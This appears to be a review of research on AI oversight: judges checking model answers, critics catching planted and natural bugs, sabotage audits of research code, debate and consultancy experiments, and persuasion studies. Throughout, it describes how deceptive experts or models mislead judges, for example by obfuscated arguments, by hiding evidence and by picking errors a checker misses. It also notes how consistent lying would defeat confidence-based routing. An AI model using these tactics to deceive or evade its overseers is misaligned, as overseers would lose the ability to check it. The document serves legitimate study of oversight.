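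Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference too small to be reliable. In an exploratory analysis, though, the participants who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong.

For the second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and gave them more time and access to the web. For each of 48 questions, participants read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that they were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". One group scored 74%, and another, which also had a list of research questions written by GPT-4, scored 73%. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.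 Ten people are too few to estimate the average well, but their results show that people could do well without seeing the model's answer.

After doing the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The same was true of a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that a participant verified may have made the conclusion seem more likely to be correct. Both studies used open consultancy without training as their baseline. Recchia and colleagues found it hard to improve on, as Kenton and colleagues had with models as judges.

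Other work suggests that the form of the help matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the rest and tested nine kinds of assistance for people on those 280. Only one kind reliably improved people's overall accuracy on them, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people the AI's search results and selected quotations but left out its reasoning and verdict.

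When the AI was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, people did about as well as without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to around 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The combined system, in which several people saw the evidence and voted on each uncertain sentence, reached 91.3%, better than either people or AI alone. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped and the full output lowered accuracy.

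To divide work between the AI and people, this system relies on the AI showing its uncertainty honestly. Jain and colleagues measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times and counting how often it gave the same verdict. When the AI is mistaken, its verdicts often vary, so the system sends the sentence to a person. An AI that lied consistently would appear confident, and the system would accept its verdict without asking anyone.

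Two further studies found that people had the same difficulty with wrong suggestions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of people with and without two kinds of assistance. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with it, but accuracy on questions the model got wrong was about 36% without help and 21% or 22% with it. Committees with help also recognised 81% or 85% of unsafe plans for AI agents, compared with 90% for committees without it. These differences between conditions may not reflect the effect of assistance alone, but looking only at average accuracy would understate how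 much such errors matter to an overseer.

If people can't get a diagnosis out of a model that would readily give it, they are unlikely to do better with one that hides it. Success shows that people can get knowledge from a model that is willing to share it, though Bowman and colleagues caution that even then direct questions may miss much of what the model knows. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, much of the participants' success depended on the model's cooperation. Participants faced 192 questions that the model had initially got wrong and answered 72 of them correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had changed its mind and argued for the right answer. In another 40, participants caught it in contradictions or worked out the answer from what it told them. A competent deceptive model would try to avoid arguing for the right answer, contradicting itself or giving participants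 information that revealed the answer.

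## Experiments that compare planted errors with natural ones

Exam questions have an answer key, so experimenters can measure exactly how often an overseer was wrong. For summaries and computer programs, there is usually no complete list of mistakes, so experimenters can't tell what share of them a reviewer has caught. Researchers therefore often plant an error themselves and count how many reviewers find it. A few have also given the same reviewers work with only accidental errors, to see whether planted errors are a fair substitute.

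### Summaries written to mislead

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison from OpenAI, made with models that are now long out of date. The researchers trained language models to write critiques, short comments that each point out a flaw in an answer. The answers were summaries of what a passage says about a given topic. Paid reviewers listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit, and some of them also saw eight critiques from the model.

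The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest. Each person wrote an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong but take time to expose. Its writer also recorded the intended flaw so that the researchers could check who had found it.

Reviewers listed about 50% more flaws with the model's critiques, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. On model-written summaries, they found at least one flaw 54% of the time without help and 78% with it. On misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. They found 0.62 flaws per misleading summary without help and 0.96 with it, counting every criticism that the summary's author accepted as valid.

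These percentages don't show that planted flaws were harder to find than natural ones. Any objection to a model-written summary counted toward the 54%, even a trivial or mistaken one, while only one particular flaw counted toward the 27%. Researchers can't score natural flaws the second way because nobody wrote them down in advance. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a commentary by a former colleague of the team, called the misleading summaries the cleanest test in the study. The commentator guessed that critiques would also help with natural errors but thought this would be much harder to measure.

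The misleading summaries also helped rule out another explanation for the gains, that reviewers shown eight suggestions may simply accept bad ones. The people who wrote those summaries judged 73% of the criticisms valid when reviewers worked alone and 71% when they had help, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A critic is useful to an overseer only if it can say what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities: producing a good answer, detecting that an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw. To put these on one scale, they had the model write two answers to a question and asked how good the chosen answer would be under three rules:

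- For production, take either answer at random.
- For detection, take the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- For explanation, have the model criticise both answers, and take the one whose critique a person finds less serious.

If the detection rule picks better answers than the explanation rule, the model can detect some of its errors that its critiques don't convey. Saunders and colleagues found this gap on summaries, where it was about the same size in small and large models, and on logic puzzles. On addition and reading comprehension, the explanation rule did better than the detection rule, perhaps because a program with the right answers checked every critique.

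The same gap appeared with planted errors. Given an honest and a misleading summary of the same text, the model picked out the honest one more reliably by judging them directly than by comparing its strongest critiques of the two. Sampling more critiques helped, but accuracy seemed to level off below that of direct judgement.

The gap matters because overseers can act only on flaws that someone points out to them. If a model can write a good answer but can't explain why a worse one is worse, training on human approval may reward the worse answer for looking good. The measurement also doesn't show whether a critic can't explain a flaw or chooses not to. Inability is more likely in a model trained to imitate human critiques, but a deceptive model reviewing its own work could produce the same gap on purpose.

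Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a summary's writer from its style and associate that writer's summaries with more flaws. It would then detect a bad summary without identifying a particular flaw that it could explain, which may account for part of the gap.

### Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to Python code that ChatGPT had written for users. They trained a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF, mostly on code into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both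 critics and the research team to find.

The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that earlier raters had marked down for a clear fault. Contractors compared reviews by people and models without knowing who had written which. They preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, yet they caught far fewer inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT.

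People found the inserted bugs harder to catch here, and the inserted bugs were also more serious on average. But the comparison makes natural bugs look easier to catch than they are, because someone had already noticed every natural bug in it. Suppose half of a model's bugs are easy and half are hard, and a typical reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each easy bug and a 10% chance of catching each hard one, which gives 50% overall. Then 90% of the bugs that a first reviewer catches will be easy ones, and a second reviewer will catch 82% of the bugs that the first one caught. Testing reviewers on known bugs can therefore make them look much better than they are.

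Two further experiments used natural errors that people had not already caught. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so the difference doesn't measure how much the critiques helped reviewers. The experiment does show that some natural errors get past a reviewer and that a critic can find them.

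The second experiment used competition problems so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve them. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, and the model's critiques made no significant difference. These bugs occurred naturally, and the critics generally failed to spot them.

Training on inserted bugs also influenced what CriticGPT looked for. The basic version, which lacked an added search step that produced longer reviews, learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted. Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training models on planted arithmetic errors did not teach them to correct their own, even though the planted errors included nearly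 all the mistakes the models made.

### Altered research code

Code for a machine-learning experiment is harder to review than a short program, because it can run perfectly and still support the wrong conclusion. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* introduced Auditing Sabotage Bench (2026), a test built from nine published research projects. For each project, a researcher made an honest version that reproduces the main finding and one or two altered versions that lead to a different finding. Auditors received the paper and the code, which had a 50% chance of being an altered version. They estimated the probability of sabotage and listed up to five fixes in order of preference.

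The main score, AUROC, is the chance that an auditor is more suspicious of a randomly chosen altered project than of a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Alterations made by | Auditor | AUROC | Right fix listed first | Right fix among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| A researcher | People helped by models | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |
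| Claude Opus 4.6 | Best result by any model | 0.80 | 68% | 73% |

The human auditors had two hours in all and started with an audit by GPT-5.2. They said that this wasn't much time and that they relied heavily on models to understand the code. Developers have since released stronger models than those used as auditors, and nine projects are too few for a precise estimate, so the scores give only a rough picture of early 2026.

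Auditors' success depended a good deal on the kind of error. Gemini nearly always included the right fix in its list of five when the error was in the logic of the code or the mathematics. Auditors did worse when the alteration was a questionable experimental design choice, and every auditor failed on four of these at least 80% of the time. A reviewer can often show that logic is wrong, but a design choice may be defensible even when it changes the result.

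Natural errors made the planted ones harder to identify. The honest versions contained bugs and odd decisions by the original researchers, which auditors often mistook for sabotage. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors tended to be too suspicious, while Claude Opus 4.6 usually put the chance of sabotage below 50% even when it had proposed the right fix. The researcher who made the alterations said that finding suspicious things was often easier than deciding whether they were deliberate. An overseer has to make that distinction to judge whether a model can be trusted, but it matters less to someone who only wants correct code, since they can fix the problem either way.

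### When planted errors are easier to catch

In the clearest recent comparison, models caught planted errors more often than natural ones. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested whether models could spot places where a scientific paper and its code disagree, using 92 natural mismatches and 543 planted ones. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted mismatches but only 41.3% of the natural ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 56.4% and 46.7%, a difference that could be partly due to chance because there were so few natural cases.

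The real and artificial mismatches also differ in content. The paper left something out in 32% of the real mismatches but only 12% of the artificial ones, and GPT-5 had the most trouble detecting this type. Reweighting its scores by type suggests that this difference accounts for only about 3 points of the 29-point gap between its scores on the two sets. The subject of the papers may matter too. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, found 47.1% of all artificial mismatches but only 41.6% of those in computer science, close to its 42.4% on real ones.

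Planted errors may be easier because whoever plants them usually has a specific mistake in mind. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to imitate students' mistakes mostly produced clean, textbook faults, while real students' errors were more varied and harder to classify. Human judges still took 84% of the models' programs for students' work and rated the models' mistakes as more plausible than the real ones.

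*BugPilot* (2025) found a similar difference between bugs that a coding agent inserted on purpose and bugs that it introduced by accident while adding a feature. The deliberate bugs lacked variety and were typically much simpler than real ones, and the accidental bugs were the most difficult for all three models tested. This suggests that asking an agent to insert bugs is a poor way to get realistic ones, though the study was about training models to repair software and bears only indirectly on whether reviewers would notice the bugs.

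Planted errors aren't always easy to find, however. The best AI reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) mentioned only 27% of the errors that researchers had inserted into 115 scientific papers, one in each. Researchers can also compare planted errors only with natural errors they know about. In *PROBE* (2026), only about 7% of the bugs that coding agents reported matched ones that the software's maintainers had fixed, but a panel of language models judged 85% of the reports valid. A test set made from the maintainers' fixes would therefore miss most of what the agents found. The fixes more often concerned visible failures, while the agents more often reported subtle errors of logic.

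OpenAI's later work on code review, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation. The researchers tested a reviewer on problems that people had already identified, and they note that this can't show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real. The reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code than in code written by its own underlying model. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could a difference in how hard the problems were.

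### Whether a planted error is a selected one

A planted error isn't necessarily one that the overseer is likely to miss. The people who wrote misleading summaries for Saunders and colleagues tried to choose such errors, but they had to rely on their own sense of what readers overlook. They couldn't try several flaws on a reviewer and keep the one that worked.

McAleese and colleagues' contractors did see a checker's response, but the rule they followed was lenient. If a critic catches a particular bug with probability c each time it runs, the chance that it misses the bug at least once in three runs is

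1 − c³.

A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of being missed at least once in three runs, which is enough to qualify. Suppose the critic catches half of a contractor's bugs 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The average catch rate is 70% across all the bugs and 59% among those that qualify. Keeping only bugs that the critic missed in all three runs would lower it to about 50%. The contractors therefore selected for errors that the critic tends to miss, but much less strictly than a deceiver with unlimited attempts could.

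The contractors also chose bugs that a model had missed, rather than bugs that human reviewers had missed. This should have made the bugs harder for models than for people, yet models still caught more of them. OpenAI replaced the contractors' critic twice during the work, and many of the bugs in the training data had been tested only against ordinary ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT, so a later version might have caught them easily.

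Auditing Sabotage Bench allowed more attempts, but for a different purpose. Each retry tested whether an alteration changed the experiment's conclusion. Most first attempts failed because small changes didn't alter the conclusion, so most of those flaws would have been useless to a saboteur even if no reviewer noticed them. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* argues that sabotage would be harder for a closely monitored model, because monitors would notice if it ran experiments without reporting them. The model would therefore have to predict both the honest result and the change that would overturn it.

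Claude Opus 4.6 could also try several ideas before settling on one. Its alterations were easier to fix than the researcher's, but even the best model auditor failed to list the right fix for 27% of them. In most earlier tests of this kind, monitors about as capable as the attacker could catch it, but those monitors usually saw every action the attacker took, including failed attempts.

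## Experiments with people in the deceptive role

Unlike a planted bug, the dishonest expert in a debate or consultancy has to defend a false answer under questioning from a judge or an opponent. For years language models were too poor at this to provide a useful test, so researchers used people instead.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes such experiments, which an OpenAI team ran in late 2019. It compares a model trained on human approval to a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. Rules that get honest answers out of the physicist might therefore also work when training models. If no rules work with people, training very capable models to be honest will probably be hard too.

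### Physics debates

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, which a small improvement over some baseline would not have shown.

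The first debates, in free text, did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand awkward questions, asked questions to gain time, and steered the discussion away from weak parts of their case. In response, the team made debaters break their arguments into short claims, and each round narrowed to a single disputed claim.

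Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. In the iceberg problem, a debater could argue that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The first half is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the second half follows only if it means the ice and the air together. Whichever half the opponent attacked, the debater could choose the meaning that supported it. To prevent this, the team let debaters question a copy of their opponent from an earlier point in the debate, who would not know which answer had since become convenient. People can't be copied, so human debaters had to approximate this, for instance by bringing in a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate.

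### The obfuscated argument

The team could not solve the next problem. Barnes found an example of it while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The argument for the wrong answer relied on Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure that the conclusion was wrong, because it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but could not find the flawed step.

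In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano used the name "obfuscated argument" for a long chain of steps, nearly all of them true, that a dishonest debater uses to support a false conclusion. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaw is. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

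A simplified example concerns RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has published them. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any by picking a suitable number X and claiming that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of such an odd form. The physics arguments looked much more like honest ones.

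Their general recipe is to find a related claim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts this claim and also asserts that it implies the answer, then defends both assertions in the same way. In formal logic, let F be the false conclusion and A a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. The debater claims

1. A
2. if A, then F.

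Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second fails because F is false, and if A is false, the first fails. Splitting each claim again gives four claims, of which one is false, and any of the four is equally likely to be the false one. After k rounds there are 2^k claims, so an honest debater who challenges one at random finds the flaw with probability

P = 1/2^k.

For ten rounds this is 1 in 1,024. The judge could check all 1,024 claims, but debate is meant to make that unnecessary.

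Here the debater does not have to know the checker's weaknesses, unlike the deceptive model that picks whichever error its checker is likely to miss. Nobody can find the flaw, including the debater who put it there. Distrusting every long argument would not help, since honest arguments can be long too. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, less than half of the structure took about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point to favour the honest side.

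As far as the team could tell, it could construct such an argument for every physics question it had been studying. This is evidence that capable people can find the strategy, but the team did not report how many judges it fooled, so the result does not show how often the strategy works. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Theorists have since proposed a different protocol, prover–estimator debate, to deal with the problem.

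### Written arguments about stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) measured judges' accuracy with a simpler kind of debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and three quotations from the story. Writers earned $0.10 whenever a judge accepted a right answer they had defended and $0.50 for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The writers had the whole story but weren't told which answers were right.

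The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. Parrish and colleagues report that accuracy in the three groups of questions ranged from 63% to 70% with the story alone and from 72% to 74% with quotations. Adding the arguments did not raise accuracy further (68–72%).

Mistrust was part of the problem. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. When judges could see the arguments, each extra quotation also made them about four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it accompanied.

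The two arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals, written by professional writers. They also kept only the better half of 32 judges and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges who had read both rounds were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When judges were more strongly encouraged to abstain if unsure, they were wrong about 13% of the time, with or without arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference in any of these comparisons.

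The people arguing for wrong answers were competent. The researchers rated a sample of rebuttals out of ten, and those for wrong answers averaged 7.1, compared with 7.9 for right answers. On questions of fact, writers with the wrong answer were at a strong disadvantage, and some took passages out of context or lied. But other questions concerned things like a story's mood, where both answers were partly defensible. Parrish and colleagues suspect that these questions make reading comprehension a particularly difficult subject for debate.

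Michael and colleagues suggest further reasons for the result. The judges could search the story, so they may have paid little attention to the arguments. They couldn't ask questions, and debaters who knew the exchange would end after one rebuttal had less reason to avoid claims that an opponent could later refute. The judges' access to the story seems especially important, because someone who can answer about three-quarters of the questions correctly without hearing any argument is a poor model of an overseer who depends on the expert.

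### Competitive debaters and hidden stories

Michael and colleagues avoided these problems by using hidden stories and open-ended debates. Nineteen people shared the roles of debater, consultant and judge between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

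Debaters and consultants were scored by the same logarithmic rule as judges, based on the final probability the judge gave their answer. Someone arguing for a wrong answer scored −1.3 if the judge gave it 40%, but −3.3 if the judge gave it 10%, so they had a reason to create doubt even when they were unlikely to win. Judges lost points for extra rounds, but debaters did not, because the penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. Separate leaderboards ranked people as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so judges saw neither speech until both were ready.

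For comparison, GPT-4 also played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were always people.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some of the questions were arguable or had wrong answer keys. Human debate came within 8.5 points of that, even though judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Judges varied considerably in skill, and the best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged.

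The scores are less encouraging than the accuracies. A judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped immediately would score −1, which is higher than the average score in every setting except human debate. Judges were often overconfident, and even in human debates they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The comparison was also not fully controlled, because the team began running consultancies in June and added GPT-4 in July, so the mix of participants differed between settings.

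Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Judges' overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%, so if half the consultants were honest, judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. GPT-4 was so much worse at lying that judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. This helps explain why judges were more accurate overall with AI consultants than with human ones. As a debater, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted had already been quoted.

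### Why judges got the answer wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human session that ended in the wrong answer and noted the causes, sometimes more than one per session. Their percentages correspond to 25 consultancies and 24 debates, so each percentage rests on only a few cases.

In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Participants exchanged advice for both roles in feedback sessions. If the judge asked for evidence for the other answer, a dishonest consultant could say there was none, but if the judge was already suspicious, it could be better to appear helpful by offering some. Judges learned to request the text around a quotation, or passages from random parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned. Choosing at random prevents the consultant from controlling which passages the judge sees, but a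 few passages from a long story may easily miss the relevant one.

In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not made good use of evidence in the story. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. A third of them ended too soon, either after a single round or as soon as the judge changed sides, before anyone could reply. Michael and colleagues point out that judges could avoid ending too soon by always waiting for one more round.

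Michael and colleagues argue that debate should work better as experts become more skilled, because honest debaters will miss less evidence, while consultancy should work worse, because dishonest consultants will hide more. Consistent with this prediction, judges were more accurate with human experts than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%) and less accurate in consultancy (74% versus 80%). Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, however, and GPT-4 differed from the people in more than skill, since its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. More skilled experts would also be better at lying, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of this on debate needs further testing.

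They also warn that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily. Rereading the transcripts is unlikely to reveal these strategies, because a researcher would have to invent them and then guess whether they would have fooled the judge. High accuracy in human debate may therefore partly reflect mistakes by the dishonest debaters.

The obfuscated argument shows that such strategies can exist, though Michael and colleagues did not find it to be a significant problem in their debates. This may be because their debates were about short stories. An honest debater who has read the story can usually find the passage that contradicts a false claim, whereas the physics debaters had no text that settled the question. Success with short stories is therefore weak evidence that debate will work on questions where even the honest expert can't trace every step.

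### Whether people are still the stronger liars

GPT-4's poor performance in 2023 was a reason to use people, but later models are much more persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with people who earned money for persuading others. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts, and earned money for right answers. The persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Quiz takers knew that the persuader could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

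| Share of answers that followed the persuader | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |

The model had a larger advantage when it was lying. These figures include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, but the model lowered accuracy below that of quiz takers who worked alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that it succeeded partly by expressing more conviction than people did.

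This setup closely resembles consultancy, so the results can be converted into an equivalent of judge accuracy. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest attempts, quiz takers would be right about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with a human persuader. In the earlier hidden-story experiment, by contrast, human consultants lowered accuracy more than models did. The two experiments differ in too many ways for these figures to measure progress in models. For example, the human persuaders here were paid online participants, while most of the human consultants in the hidden-story experiment were practised debaters.

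Claude's influence weakened over the course of the quiz, while that of human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the model was unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people discover this. Participants answered difficult questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right did no better.

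Participants in the human–AI comparison did get feedback, and still trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% compared with 65%). Jones and colleagues found little sign that the truth was easier to argue for than a falsehood, except when participants were already very confident in their own answer. This suggests that a judge facing a single expert can't count on false arguments sounding worse. It doesn't refute the idea behind debate, because no opponent was present to expose the falsehood. The judges in the hidden-story debates, like Bowman and colleagues' participants, learned the right answer after every session. An overseer who doesn't learn the right answers might be much slower to notice a dishonest expert.

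Untrained participants are an easy standard to beat, and comparisons between models and people have given mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of this variation to differences in context. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports a much harder test, with 18,978 conversations in four experiments. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, who could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive, and they kept their advantage after experts had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written at key moments.

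Much of this advantage came from quantity. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and in messages of human length. A strict length limit in a debate, such as the 750 characters per turn in the hidden-story experiment, would remove some of this advantage, and the debaters in that experiment did not have to reply at conversational speed. An overseer reading a model's unrestricted output would not have this protection. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues studied political persuasion, where there is often no agreed right answer, so their results show a general skill that a liar could use but do not show success at lying.

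People are therefore no longer the obvious choice for the most persuasive opponent. The persuasion studies do not show whether people or models are better at hiding evidence, because the persuader never had a long document that the other party could not see. Having such a document was the consultants' main advantage in the hidden-story experiment. To use that advantage, a consultant must write convincingly, work out which passage would expose the lie, and keep the judge from asking for it.

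### What human liars add, and what they lack

The human consultants were skilled at arguing and had months of practice at lying to the same small group of judges. GPT-4 worked from a set of rules and a couple of example transcripts, and had no record of which lies had worked in earlier sessions. People could also invent tactics the organisers had not thought of, as the physics debaters did, and they had no safety training to make them reluctant to mislead.

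But people produce arguments slowly. The hidden-story experiment took seven months to produce 413 sessions, and a training process can try far more arguments than that against a judge. Human debaters are also no more capable than other humans. Barnes and colleagues thought a protocol that withstood even the most devious human debaters might fail against superhuman ones. They also thought it would be very hard to gain confidence on this point.

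Neither the people nor GPT-4 chose when to lie, which affects how far the results apply outside the experiment. Suppose judges believe honest consultants 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40% of the time, as in the human consultancies, but only 1 answer in 100 is a lie. Out of 10,000 answers, judges would reject 60 of the 100 lies and 1,188 of the 9,900 honest answers, or about 20 honest answers for every lie. Overseers would probably respond by trusting the expert more, and would then catch fewer lies.

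## Experiments with models told to argue for a wrong answer

A language model can write an argument in seconds and can argue either side of any question, so it can produce far more debates than a team of people. In 2023 this was of limited use, because GPT-4 was so unconvincing when arguing for wrong answers that human judges did about as well questioning one copy of it (consultancy) as watching two copies debate. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clearer result from debates and consultancies with GPT-4's successor, GPT-4-Turbo. Later experimenters borrowed much of its method.

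### How an experimenter assigns a lie

Khan and colleagues kept the setup of the human debates, with two-option questions from QuALITY about science-fiction stories that only the experts could read.

Each expert gets a prompt that explains the game, gives the question and both answers, and names the answer it must defend. The prompts for the two debaters are almost identical, and neither identifies the correct answer, although a model that has read the story can often work it out. Khan and colleagues advise against writing a special prompt for the liar, because it could change the liar's behavior in ways that give it away, and because in real use nobody would know which side should receive it. Kenton and colleagues, who adapted these prompts, told consultants but not debaters that winning was "the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

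The expert first plans its case in a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent can see. It then writes a public argument and marks any quotations. A program looks for each quotation in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations.

Sessions last three rounds. Each of the two debaters may write up to 150 words a round, and a consultant up to 300, so the judge reads at most 900 words under either protocol. The limit matters because model judges tend to prefer longer arguments, even when they are worse.

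In consultancy, the experimenters have the model argue for the right answer in one session and the wrong answer in another, then average the two results:

judge accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected).

In debate, two copies of the same model argue for opposing answers. Model judges favour answers in certain positions, so Khan and colleagues had them judge every debate twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time.

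### Results with hidden stories

The main results used GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, but without access to the story.

| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No expert | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

The model judge learned little from the consultant. Accuracy in consultancy equals 50% plus half the difference between how often the judge believes a truthful consultant and how often it believes a lying one, so the model judge's score of 54% means a difference of only 8 percentage points. For human judges, the difference was about 56 points.

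The human results come from 953 judgements by 21 people on 47 questions. The unaided score comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the comparison with it is less exact. Unlike the judges in the earlier experiment with human debaters, these judges did not learn the correct answers during the test. Some could question the debaters, but this made no difference to their accuracy.

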